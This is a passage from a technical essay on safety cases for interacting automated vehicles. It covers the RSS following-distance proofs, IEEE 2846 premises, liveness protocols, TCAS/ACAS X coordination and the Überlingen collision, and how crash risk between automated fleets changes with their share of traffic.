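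A deadline partly repairs the second promise. "Moves within 20 seconds of stopping" is, strictly speaking, a safety property, because it is broken at a definite moment. If each car's promise again has to last one step longer than its assumption, neither car's delay excuses the other's, and both must move by the deadline. "Moves within 5 seconds of the other car" would not have this effect, because it never requires either car to move first. Like the cloakroom's 100-second rule, the deadline still leaves livelock possible.

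Somebody therefore has to decide which car goes first. Whalen (2012) describes a verification tool that can handle circular dependencies between components if the user chooses where to break the cycle. An engineer who designs a single aircraft can make that choice. If two companies build the cars, the choice would have to come from something they share, such as a common driving rule.

A safety case could still use the sound circular argument despite the GSN rule. The two companies could state "neither car crosses the line" as one joint goal. They could support it with the induction proof as evidence and a separate claim that each car can brake as the proof requires. The joint goal doesn't fit in either company's own safety case, so it needs a module that both companies accept.

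### Assumptions that never reach the contract

The proof about the line covers only the two cars. If a van hits car A from behind and pushes it across the line, A has broken its promise even though B did everything right. Rushby's *Compositional Certification* states the general requirement that components must be unable to affect each other except through known interfaces, even when something has failed. Engineers can come close to this inside a computer by giving each program its own memory and processing time. A street has no such partitions, so ice, glare and impatient drivers can affect whether a car keeps its promise.

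The contract must also cover faults. Rushby points out that certification differs from ordinary verification because it must account for failures and hazards, and suggests possibly separating normal from abnormal cases. For the two robotaxis, the abnormal case could require a car with weak brakes to slow down much earlier. The other car would then need its own guarantee that still holds if the first one slides over the line.

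Even in normal operation, people leave assumptions out. SCSC call it "extremely difficult" to know which context is sufficient, relevant and important to record for a complex system, and recommend checklists of known errors, such as mismatched units. The 20-second deadline could fail for a similar reason. If each company starts the clock when both cars have stopped, and one car keeps creeping forward, the clock never starts. The companies could mean different things by "stopped" even if they publish the same words.

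Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, argue that the problem gets worse as safety functions depend more on perceiving and predicting their surroundings. Their example is an infrared camera that can detect workers only if their body heat is visible through their clothes. No other component can guarantee that, so the assumption has to become a restriction on clothing. A factory can impose that restriction on its workers, but a robotaxi company can't impose it on pedestrians. Adler and Klaes recommend that each safety case also include an argument that its list of assumptions is complete. Reviewers can then challenge that argument, though a convincing one may be as hard to write as the list itself.

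The evidence behind a contract may not transfer either. According to Graydon and Bate's *The Nature and Content of Safety Contracts*, much of the review, analysis and test evidence that developers provide for certification is specific to one system. A test showing that B clears a gap when it meets another B is little evidence of how it behaves when it meets an A.

### Companies that won't share and drivers who can't sign

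A robotaxi company may be reluctant to publish even its assumptions, since they reveal what its cars can't do. As a compromise, an independent body could inspect the full argument in confidence and issue a conditional certificate that states only the guarantees and demands. Companies would have to trust that body, and the certificate would still reveal some information to competitors. For example, from a published limit on how long a car waits, a competitor could learn how long its own car has to hold out before the other one yields.

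Human drivers don't agree to a contract, so a developer can measure how often they behave in a certain way but can't guarantee that they will. If drivers break the limits that the induction proof assumes in 1 of every 1,000 encounters, the proof covers only the other 999, and the safety case needs a separate argument about what the robotaxi does in the remaining one. An airspace manager can refuse entry to a drone with a bad reputation, but a robotaxi has to share the street with whoever is there.

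Every robotaxi therefore needs a way of driving that doesn't depend on any contract, much like the baler's lowest guarantee. If robotaxis make up 5% of traffic, and a car meets other vehicles in that proportion, contracts can apply to at most one encounter in twenty, which makes them a poor foundation for the car's general safety. But standoffs between robotaxis fall within that 5%, and a contract could replace the hand signals that drivers used to resolve them.

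Contracts would also make it easier to assign responsibility when a vehicle violates one. They help less when every vehicle meets its contract and somebody is hurt anyway, because the fault then lies in how the contracts combine. In the airspace design, that fault would be in the airspace's own safety case, which has an owner. For the baler, the supplier of the application would be responsible. With two robotaxis, each company could present a complete and accurate module, and nobody would have to correct the fault unless the companies had appointed an owner for the joint goal.

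## Proofs that rest on shared driving rules

Two robotaxi companies would not have to negotiate over each pair of cars if every car followed the same published rules and someone had proved that cars following them can't collide. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, having developed them at Mobileye, a supplier of driving technology.

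"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" calls for a proof of safety because testing takes too long. It estimates that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that it causes no more than one death per billion hours of driving, and that those miles would have to be driven again after any change to its planning software. It also argues that ISO 26262 was not designed for situations in which several road users react to one another.

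### Five rules and a formula

RSS starts from five rules of careful driving:

1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't insist on your right of way.
4. Take care where you can't see much.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then put these rules into mathematical form. Under the first rule, a car must keep enough distance to stop even if the car in front brakes hard without warning. The minimum distance is

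$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right\}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at $a$ until it responds and then brakes at no less than $b_r$, while the front car brakes at no more than $b_f$.

Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s², and the front car brakes at up to 8 m/s².

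| | Rear car credited with 4 m/s² | Rear car credited with 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Rear car's travel before it responds | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
| Rear car's braking distance from 21 m/s | 55.1 m | 27.6 m |
| Front car's braking distance | 25 m | 25 m |
| Minimum distance | 40.4 m | 12.8 m |

A lane of 5-metre cars carries about 1,590 cars an hour at the longer distance and about 4,040 at the shorter one. A developer therefore has a good commercial reason to assume its car can brake hard. The safety case has to show that the car can brake that hard, including on worn tyres and a wet road.

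### Why nobody collides if everybody complies

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The rear car must then make what RSS calls the proper response. In the example with weaker braking, it may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² for half a second, then must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again. If it stops first, it must stay stopped until the situation is no longer dangerous. The front car may brake at up to 8 m/s².

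The proof is by induction from one safe moment to the next. The cars start at a safe distance. If the distance later becomes too short, the gap at the first moment this happens is just long enough for the proper response to work. That response keeps the cars apart until the distance is safe again or the rear car has stopped. The same argument applies from the next safe moment, so the cars never collide.

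The result for pairs extends to a whole road. A car works out its response to each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest limit. The limits don't contradict one another because they only restrict acceleration or require braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this would fail if a car also had to speed up whenever somebody approached fast from behind, because a car between a tailgater and a braking leader would have to speed up and brake at once.

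"On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars" extends the rules to junctions, pedestrians and road users hidden from view, and proves that no collisions occur if everybody complies, a result it calls "utopia". The proof covers only collisions, so a line of compliant cars could still amplify a slowdown.

The idea is older than RSS. *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a survey of the computer scientist Nancy Lynch's work, describes a 1998 project that proved under what conditions a line of automated vehicles avoids crashes after one of them brakes as hard as it can. More recently, *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to confirm that RSS prevents collisions between cars driving one behind the other. Extending such proofs is laborious because, according to *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated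 Driving* (2023), each driving scenario needs its own rule and proof, although engineers can build the proof for a complex scenario from proofs for simpler ones.

Every such proof depends on the values it assumes. Suppose the rear car keeps a gap of 12.8 metres because its maker assumed braking of at most 8 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 32 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails in this case and that the rear car can't know how good the other car's brakes are. It would be safe to assume unlimited braking, but each car would then have to treat the one ahead as if it were standing still, which would make normal traffic impossible. They therefore want regulators to set the values.

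### IEEE 2846 as a list of premises

IEEE, a professional engineering association that publishes standards, issued IEEE 2846 in April 2022. The standard lists assumptions about other road users that developers must consider when building safety models such as RSS. In its overview of the standard, IEEE (2022) defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has a "credible or measurable rate of occurrence". The overview covers seven driving scenarios, such as following another vehicle or approaching a junction with a blocked view. For each, it lists the quantities that need a limit, such as how hard a leading vehicle brakes or how fast a pedestrian crosses.

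The overview gives these limits as symbols, so somebody has to choose the numbers. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) extracted values from driving scenarios using the standard's method. Regulators had set very few values by early 2022. One came from a German rule that lets an automated vehicle assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². With that value, both distances in the example grow by 5 metres, to 45.4 and 17.8 metres.

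In a safety case, the claim "the robotaxi does not run into the vehicle ahead" could rest on the RSS proof and on the premise "vehicles ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s²". It would be better to make this premise a goal than to record it as an assumption. The safety case's author could support the goal with braking data from the city and attach an indicator that counts how often vehicles brake harder than this. A reviewer could use IEEE 2846 to check whether the case has left out a premise, such as a limit on how fast a cyclist moves sideways.

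The list is less useful for assumption A2, that the other road user goes first. The closest scenario in the overview is an oncoming vehicle whose path briefly crosses that of the car under study. The limits cover how hard the oncoming vehicle accelerates, how weakly it brakes and how slowly it responds, but not how long it may wait.

IEEE 2846 does not guarantee the safety of the overall system, and errors in perception and prediction are outside its scope, according to IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety* page. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, add that the standard does not guarantee that two conforming vehicles are safe with each other. The working group's 2022 slides therefore oversell the standard when they present it as the only one that provides a framework for acceptable risk.

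The group is still extending the standard. IEEE's *ADS Behavioral Safety Working Group May 2026 Status Report* (2026) announces an amendment that adds more scenarios and road users. It follows a separate 2025 guide on applying the assumptions. The report lists eight voting companies, including Waymo and Zoox but not Tesla. Waymo and Zoox, two of the three companies whose cars blocked one another in Austin, therefore already have a group in which they could agree on a rule.

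### A protocol that also proves progress

RSS would not have ended that standoff. When two oncoming cars have braked to a halt, its rules allow each car to back away but don't require either to do so. In *Rules of the Road*, Cai, Phan-Minh and colleagues (2020) note that RSS does not guarantee progress. They designed a protocol for which they could prove both safety and liveness.

Their cars move on a grid in discrete time steps. In each step:

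1. Every car chooses the action it would like to take, using a ranked set of ten specifications.
2. The cars take turns, starting with those furthest ahead.
3. A car that wants to change lanes sends a request to any car behind or beside it whose plan conflicts with the change.
4. The car with the most tokens wins the conflict. A car gains a token whenever it fails to make progress and returns to zero when it succeeds. Identity numbers settle ties.
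5. The losing car brakes or continues straight ahead.

For safety, each car keeps a backup plan of braking as hard as possible until it stops. No car may take an action that would make its own or another car's backup plan unsafe. So if every car has a safe backup plan at one step, every car has one at the next, and the proof again proceeds by induction.

Tokens support the liveness proof, because a car that keeps waiting eventually outbids its rivals. But the cars could still fill a loop of streets around a block, each waiting for the space ahead. To rule this out, Cai and colleagues require

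$$N < M - 1$$

where $N$ is the number of cars in the whole road network and $M$ is the number of grid points in its smallest loop, leaving out intersections. If the smallest loop has 40 points, the guarantee covers at most 38 cars, even if the network is an entire city. They acknowledge that this limit is conservative.

The proofs also need every car to run the protocol, every message to arrive correctly, and every intersection to have traffic lights. Roads have at most two lanes in each direction, and nothing may obstruct a drivable point. The model has perfect sensing and no pedestrians or cyclists.

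Cai and colleagues ran 100 simulations of 250 steps on each of three maps, with more cars than the liveness proof allows. No cars collided or became deadlocked. On average, 77% of the cars reached their destinations on a straight road, but only 36% and 43% on the two city maps. New cars kept entering, so many of those that did not arrive may have run out of time.

The protocol doesn't yet cover the narrow gap. Cars send requests only to cars facing the same way, and the parked cars that create the gap would violate the condition about obstacles. The tokens could still give two companies the shared tie-breaker they need, because the car that had waited longer would go first, and an identity number would decide between cars that had waited equally long.

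### Ice and uncertain measurements

In *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) examined RSS with support from Intel. They calculated safe following distances at 25 m/s for different road conditions, measuring braking in g (1 g is about 9.8 m/s²). If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g, the rear car needs 40.5 metres. If the rear car is on ice and can brake at only 0.05 g, it needs 695 metres. A car therefore can't use one of these distances everywhere, because 40.5 metres would be unsafe on ice and 695 metres would be absurdly long in better conditions.

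The rear car can't settle this by measuring the average friction of the road, because the front car's tyres may be on a cleared track while its own are on ice. The rear car's other measurements are uncertain too. In the 40-metre example, overestimating the front car's speed by 1 m/s makes the calculated distance 2.6 metres too short. Filtering sensor data makes large errors rarer but can't rule them out.

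Koopman and colleagues also found that the formula can fail when the rear car brakes harder than the front car. The formula compares where the cars stop, but they can collide before then. Suppose that in the earlier example the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 5 m/s². The formula gives a minimum distance of zero, but the rear car needs 2.9 metres to avoid hitting the front car while both are still moving. The original derivation assumes that the rear car brakes less hard than the front car, and the mathematics is correct under that assumption. Before accepting the proof as evidence, an assessor should check that the car stays within the conditions the proof assumes.

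One proposed remedy is to divide the operational design domain into many narrow ones. One might cover a dry, flat motorway at 54 to 56 mph, and another an icy hill. Engineers can prove a safe distance for each. The car may still choose the wrong domain, so it should switch to a cautious one before a bridge in near-freezing weather, even if it hasn't detected ice. It is sensible to separate the proof of a safe distance from the choice of domain, though that choice still needs statistical evidence.

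*VLM-CASE* (2026) also argues that no single set of values suits all conditions, and proposes using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, to adapt the safety limits to the context. A safety case for such a car would need evidence of how often the model misjudges the road.

### People who break the rules

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no car can prevent every crash, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from driving into it. They claim only that a car following RSS won't cause a crash. The fifth rule also requires a car to avoid a crash that somebody else's mistake would cause, if it can do so safely.

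The RSS paper's own example shows where this promise becomes awkward. A robotaxi follows a human driver at the correct distance. The human gets too close to a stationary car, swerves around it at the last moment and drives on. The robotaxi, which couldn't see the stationary car, hits it. Under RSS, the robotaxi could assume that the driver in front was keeping a safe distance, so it isn't responsible. The human broke the rules but wasn't in the collision. Always allowing for a hidden stationary car would require a gap of at least 45 metres at 30 m/s, even with braking of 10 m/s², and many motorway drivers keep much less.

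Another objection, raised in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025), is that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a vehicle helps other road users by departing from the proper response.

Whoever is responsible, the developer has to estimate how often other people break the rules and how often the robotaxi can still avoid them. *Vision Zero* (2019) adapts RSS to driver-assistance systems so that cars with human drivers would also brake early enough. That could reduce violations by drivers, but the system would not cover pedestrians and cyclists.

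### Different settings and too much caution

Even when every car follows RSS, companies can choose different values for it. For example, company A might assume that no car brakes harder than 8 m/s², while company B allows its own cars to brake at up to 10 m/s². Each car complies with its maker's version of RSS, but a car from A may follow a car from B too closely. Neither company would find this interaction hazard by testing its own cars together.

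A only has to assume a limit at least as high as the one B's cars obey, so the companies don't need identical values. They could publish both figures and compare them. Capping every car's braking at 8 m/s² might make a car take longer to stop for a child, and Koopman and colleagues warn that too strict a cap would cause more collisions of other kinds. Assuming a higher limit, as the German rule does, avoids that problem but requires longer gaps.

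Critics complain that the longer gaps RSS requires make cars too cautious. *A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) simulated an intersection without traffic lights. Under an RSS strategy, the average delay was 20 seconds even at 200 vehicles per lane per hour. When demand rose from 400 to 800, almost no more vehicles got through, so the intersection was already blocked at 400.

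Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues made usefulness a design goal, and they reply that well-chosen parameter values allow agile driving. The simulation suggests that safe distances alone aren't enough where nobody has priority. It doesn't refute the claim about agile driving, because the better strategy also used communication and clearly assigned right of way.

*Agent-Agnostic Centralized Training for Decentralized Multi-Agent Cooperative Driving* (2024) found a similar contrast in simulations of a motorway on-ramp. Throughput on the ramp fell to about 30% when 80% of the vehicles were conservative automated ones, and tripled when the same share were trained to cooperate. Cautious cars can apparently keep traffic moving if they also coordinate.

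### New results for mixed traffic

Research from 2026 mostly confirms that the hard part is combining vehicles that somebody else controls. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) notes that RSS applies to all vehicles but uses it from the viewpoint of one car, because the developer doesn't control the others. *CoSafe* (2026) argues that taking over a single car can't reliably resolve conflicts between individually reasonable decisions.

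Progress also still requires a separate proof. *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026) explains that constraints on pairs of vehicles can identify unsafe positions, but deadlock and livelock depend on a sequence of reactions. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets learning agents rely on one another's guarantees after a computation confirms that all the guarantees hold jointly, but these cover only safety properties.

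Li and colleagues replace the shared rule with a shared test. A regulator publishes a set of reference vehicles, and each company tests its car only against those. The aim is for all cars that pass to be compatible with one another, including cars not yet designed.

An ordinary pass doesn't achieve this. In a simplified version of their example, vehicles are points on a line, and two vehicles are compatible if they are no more than 10 units apart. With one reference point at 0, vehicles at −8 and 8 both pass, although they are 16 apart and so incompatible. If the regulator adds a second reference point at 10, only vehicles from 0 to 10 pass, and any two of them are compatible. With a more demanding reference set, fewer vehicles pass, but the regulator can rely on more of those that do.

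This approach could cover standoffs, because the regulator can count a blocked street as an unacceptable outcome. But the reference vehicles must be compatible with one another from the start, so the three cars from Austin would not qualify without changes. Human drivers could qualify only if the regulator disregarded sufficiently unlikely outcomes rather than counting every possible collision. Li and colleagues show that tests against the reference set may fail to identify some compatible vehicles. Their case studies are a line of braking vehicles and a simulated warehouse, both much simpler than a city street.

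### What a proof adds to a safety case

In *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, Hasuo (2022) describes RSS as a way to break safety down into concrete conditions that people can check. In a safety case, an RSS proof replaces an open-ended list of encounters with a short list of premises. A company that relies on RSS therefore doesn't have to repeat its following-distance tests when a competitor updates its cars, as long as those cars still obey the same braking limit.

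Most of the premises remain empirical.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Cars that follow the rules don't collide | Proof |
| The software follows the rules | Code verification, and monitors that compare the car with the model |
| The car can brake at 4 m/s² or more | Brake tests with worn tyres and on wet roads |
| The car measures distances and speeds accurately enough | Sensor tests across the operational design domain |
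| Vehicles ahead brake at no more than 8 m/s² | Driving data, and limits published by other companies |
| Traffic keeps moving | A separate liveness proof where its conditions hold, otherwise measured waiting times |

The claim about traffic depends on all four premises that connect it to the proof. If each premise fails in 1 of every 10,000 hard-braking events, the proof may not apply in as many as 4 of them. This upper limit holds even if the failures are related, as when ice reduces braking and snow covers the sensors. The collision rate should be lower, since a false premise doesn't always lead to a crash, but the developer needs data to show how much lower.

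The shared braking limit needs a joint owner to choose it, check that cars obey it, and revise it when better brakes or tyres make it obsolete. The proof can do without one because any company can cite it once it is published.

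## Measuring interaction risk in simulation and on the road

A safety case needs measurements to check any premise that a proof leaves open. Aviation engineers have been taking such measurements for decades on machines that react to each other. Airliners carry an automatic system that tells the pilots to climb or descend in the last minute before a possible collision. Most use TCAS (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), and ACAS X is its successor. When two aircraft with these systems meet, both systems react to the same danger at once, so regulators need to know how they behave in pairs.

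Engineers compare versions of collision avoidance software in simulation because accidents are too rare to compare them by their records in flight. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the current rate for jet airliners at about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours. Airliners fly a little over 75 million hours a year, so that rate means one collision worldwide every eight or nine years.

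### How two aircraft agree on who climbs

TCAS projects both flight paths forward in straight lines. If the aircraft will come too close too soon, it works out where a standard climb and a standard descent would lead, allowing five seconds for the pilot to react. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that provides enough separation.

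If both aircraft did this independently, both might choose to climb. The aircraft with the lower transponder address, a fixed identity number, therefore chooses first. It sends the other a "do not climb" or "do not descend" message, and the other picks any manoeuvre that complies. This rule breaks the kind of tie that keeps two robotaxis waiting at a narrow gap. Katz and colleagues note that choosing the best joint manoeuvre would be better in principle, but it requires more communication and is difficult under high uncertainty.

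ACAS X uses the same messages but replaces the hand-written rules with a table of costs. Engineers calculate the table backwards from the moment of collision. For a situation $s$ and a piece of advice $a$, the cost is

$$Q(s,a) = c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Here $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that situation $s'$ comes next, and the last term assumes the system gives the best advice from then on. The cost is high for a collision and low for an alert or a change of advice, so the system issues an alert only when doing so lowers the expected total cost.

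The calculation assumes that the other aircraft accelerates at random, not that it follows advice of its own. The system coordinates later, when it reads the table and adds a large penalty to any advice that conflicts with the other aircraft's message. So the table doesn't depend on which software the other aircraft runs, as long as that aircraft respects the messages. This matters because ACAS X and TCAS will be in use together for years. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, accepts ACAS X as an alternative but requires it to remain fully interoperable with TCAS.

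### Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The only air traffic controller on duty was moving between two radar screens and noticed the danger late. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* gives the timeline.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
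| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people aboard die |

The two TCAS units had coordinated correctly, but the crews had no shared rule for what to do when TCAS and the controller disagreed. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The Tupolev's manual gave priority to the controller's instructions, while the Boeing operator's manual gave priority to TCAS. Investigators concluded that each crew had followed its own training procedures. They also listed the Tupolev's descent against the TCAS advice as an immediate cause, and criticised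 the international rules as incomplete and partly contradictory.

TCAS could still have helped by telling the Boeing to climb once the Tupolev was clearly descending. Version 7.0, then in use, could reverse its advice like this, but often failed to do so when two aircraft close together in height were both climbing or both descending. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) reports that European modelling had revealed this flaw in early 2000, and that engineers believe it also played a part in a near collision over Japan in January 2001. The *SIR Final Report* (2004) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, gives a mid-2002 estimate of 4.7 late reversals per million flight hours in which the other aircraft was disobeying its advice.

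Version 7.1 checks whether aircraft are complying and reverses the advice sooner. Simulations had exposed the flaw two years before the accident, but the fix became mandatory only through a European rule of 2011, more than a decade after the simulations.

### Building the encounters

Engineers simulate encounters between aircraft with an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they are close together. They extract close encounters from radar recordings and fit two networks of probabilities, one for how an encounter begins and another for how it changes from one moment to the next. They can then generate as many new encounters as they need from these networks, which preserve relationships in the data, such as the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster.

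EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) draws on 12 million flight hours of radar data. These contained about 1.6 million close encounters, of which only 22,876 were close enough to contribute to the safety model. The engineers set every simulated pair of aircraft to pass within 500 feet horizontally, because the systems under test give only vertical advice. They let the vertical distance vary widely so that they could also detect cases where the system made a harmless encounter dangerous.

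Some of the recorded aircraft had been reacting to TCAS. Those reactions would have made the encounters look safer than they were before TCAS intervened, so EUROCONTROL removed them wherever the recordings included a TCAS message.

Near collisions are rare even in such a model, so Espindle and colleagues drew dangerous encounters more often than they occur and corrected for this by weighting each encounter. An encounter with probability $P(x)$ in the airspace and $Q(x)$ in the simulation gets weight $P(x)/Q(x)$, so one drawn ten times too often counts as a tenth of an encounter.

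Flight tests are mainly a check on the simulator. Katz and colleagues report that the ACAS X team flew 279 scripted encounters during development, which is far too few to estimate a small probability but enough to expose errors in the simulation and problems with the alerts.

Simulations also have to vary the starting positions in small steps. Downes and Chung, in *Hazards in Advising Autonomy*, simulated a drone and another aircraft that start half a nautical mile apart. Both obey the Rules of the Air, which settle who gives way, yet from one starting angle they pass within 449 feet of each other. When the angle changes by nine degrees, the drone's emergency manoeuvre overrides the rules and the two come no closer than 1,788 feet. The model is a simple two-dimensional prototype, but it produces a hazard without either aircraft breaking the rules.

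### The risk ratio

A near collision in these studies means that two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. The simulator runs each encounter with and without the system, and the risk ratio is

$$RR = \frac{P(\text{near collision with the system})}{P(\text{near collision without it})}$$

The numerator of the risk ratio includes unresolved near collisions, which would have happened anyway, and induced ones, which happen only because of the system. For TCAS version 7.1, Espindle and colleagues found a risk ratio of 1.59% when both aircraft carry the system and both crews follow its instructions. In a million encounters, there would be about 3,100 near collisions without TCAS. TCAS would leave about 40 of those unresolved and induce about 10 new ones.

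If one crew ignores its advice, the ratio rises to 9.61%, of which 4.27 percentage points are induced. The system then causes nearly half of the remaining risk, because the crew that follows its advice manoeuvres on the assumption that the other crew will too. The total alone would not show this.

The published ratios also show how much a small amount of disobedience matters. Suppose each crew ignores its advice 10% of the time, independently of the other. Then both obey in 81% of encounters, one does in 18%, and neither does in 1%, where TCAS has no effect:

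$$0.81 \times 1.59\% + 0.18 \times 9.61\% + 0.01 \times 100\% \approx 4.0\%$$

The risk is about two and a half times what it would be with perfect compliance.

EUROCONTROL used the same measure to decide whether ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for large aircraft, was good enough for Europe. Over the whole airspace, ACAS Xa had a risk ratio of 3.7% to 4.2%, compared with about 4.9% for TCAS 7.1. It also gave 60% fewer alerts than TCAS 7.1 in recorded encounters, and the remaining risk when one crew ignored its advice was up to 47% lower. EUROCONTROL separately tested pairs of one ACAS Xa and one TCAS aircraft. Without sensor noise, their risk ratio was under 0.2%, about the same as when both aircraft had the same system.

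However, in one altitude band, from 5,000 to 13,500 feet, ACAS Xa did worse than TCAS when both aircraft carried a system. It induced more near collisions, mostly when one aircraft was chasing the other vertically and ACAS Xa's advice made them cross. EUROCONTROL devoted 6.6 million of its 9 million safety encounters to this group in order to measure such a small difference. It still recommended ACAS Xa because the added risk was tiny compared with the overall gain. That decision seems reasonable, and EUROCONTROL could make it openly because it had broken the average down by altitude and type of pair.

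### How often automated vehicles meet

Meetings between two automated vehicles, which are the ones that matter for interaction hazards, are still uncommon on roads. If a share $p$ of vehicles is automated and vehicles meet at random, both vehicles are automated in $p^2$ of all two-vehicle meetings. For any one automated vehicle, the other vehicle is automated in a share $p$ of its meetings. When $p$ grows from 1% to 20%, the share of all two-vehicle meetings grows 400-fold and the share for each automated vehicle grows 20-fold. The share of three-vehicle meetings in which all three are automated, like the one in Austin, grows 8,000-fold.

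In a city with 100 million two-vehicle meetings in some period, the pairs would be:

| Share automated | Two human drivers | One of each | Two automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98,010,000 | 1,980,000 | 10,000 |
| 20% | 64,000,000 | 32,000,000 | 4,000,000 |

Vehicles in real traffic don't meet at random. If all the automated vehicles stay in districts with a quarter of the city's traffic, they make up 4% of the traffic there and meet each other about 40,000 times instead of 10,000.

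Suppose that at a share of 1%, none of the 10,000 meetings between automated vehicles ends in a crash. The rule of three, which comes from the same calculation as the validation targets under ISO 21448, gives an upper limit for the true crash rate. If $n$ independent meetings pass without a crash, the rate is at most about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Here that is 3 crashes per 10,000 meetings. At a share of 20%, the same rate would produce

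$$4{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 1{,}200$$

crashes in an equally long period. The true number may well be close to zero, but a perfect record at 1% can't rule out 1,200.

The record is even weaker evidence about crashes between different companies' vehicles. If one company owns 90% of the automated vehicles and another owns the rest, only about 1,800 of the 10,000 meetings are between the two fleets. Even if none of those meetings ends in a crash, the crash rate between the fleets could still be as high as about 1 in 600 meetings.

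The city would need 3 million meetings without a crash to support a claim of at most one crash per million meetings. That takes 300 such periods at a share of 1% and less than one at 20%. The city can therefore collect the evidence for a high share quickly only once it already has that share.

### What driverless fleets' crash records measure

Waymo has the largest public record, covering more than 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas through June 2026. Compared with human benchmarks, Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse. The 82% reduction amounts to 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 for Waymo's cars and roughly 1,030 for human drivers over the same distance. The previous update, Waymo (2026), covered 220 million miles through March, so the fleet added about 50 million miles in three months.

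This is strong evidence about how the cars interact with human drivers at their current share of traffic. The comparison counts every crash involving a Waymo car, regardless of who was at fault. If Waymo's cars often braked unexpectedly and were hit from behind, those collisions would be included. Quartz (2026) reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, but notes that analysts consider the data limited because the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped.

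The headline crash figures are much weaker evidence about automated vehicles meeting each other, because they don't separate those crashes from the rest. In an invented example, a fleet's crash rate with human-driven vehicles is 82% below the benchmark, but its crash rate per meeting is five times as high when the other vehicle is automated. If 1% of the vehicles it meets are automated, its overall reduction is still 81%. At 20%, the reduction falls to 68% with the same cars.

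Some harm never enters the record. A standoff that delays an ambulance involves no crash. If an automated car slows slightly and the slowdown grows along a line of traffic until two human drivers collide half a mile back, the automated car wasn't involved in the collision. Waymo describes the data as "retrospective validation" and judges its cars' readiness by other methods. It is right to do so, because the data describe the mix of traffic the cars have driven in so far.

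### Simulating a higher share

A simulation can supply the pairs that the road doesn't yet provide. Let $c_{HH}$ be the crash rate per meeting for two human drivers, $c_{AH}$ for one of each, and $c_{AA}$ for two automated vehicles. The average over all meetings is

$$C(p) = (1-p)^2 c_{HH} + 2p(1-p)\,c_{AH} + p^2 c_{AA}$$

The table sets $c_{HH}$ to 1 and $c_{AH}$ to 0.18, a rough value based on Waymo's 82% reduction. $c_{AA}$ is unknown, so the table compares a low guess with a high one.

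| Share automated | Crashes if $c_{AA} = 0.05$ | Crashes if $c_{AA} = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 70.0% | 73.4% |
| 50% | 35.3% | 56.5% |
| 100% | 5% | 90% |

When 1% of traffic is automated, the two columns are too close to tell apart. In the last column, the roads get safer until slightly more than half of the traffic is automated and then get more dangerous again, so extrapolating from the early improvement would give a badly wrong result.

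As with the scenario classes in SOTIF testing, a developer can estimate the rate for each kind of pair once and then calculate the result for any share. If the simulated cars come from several companies, the developer needs a separate rate for each combination of companies.

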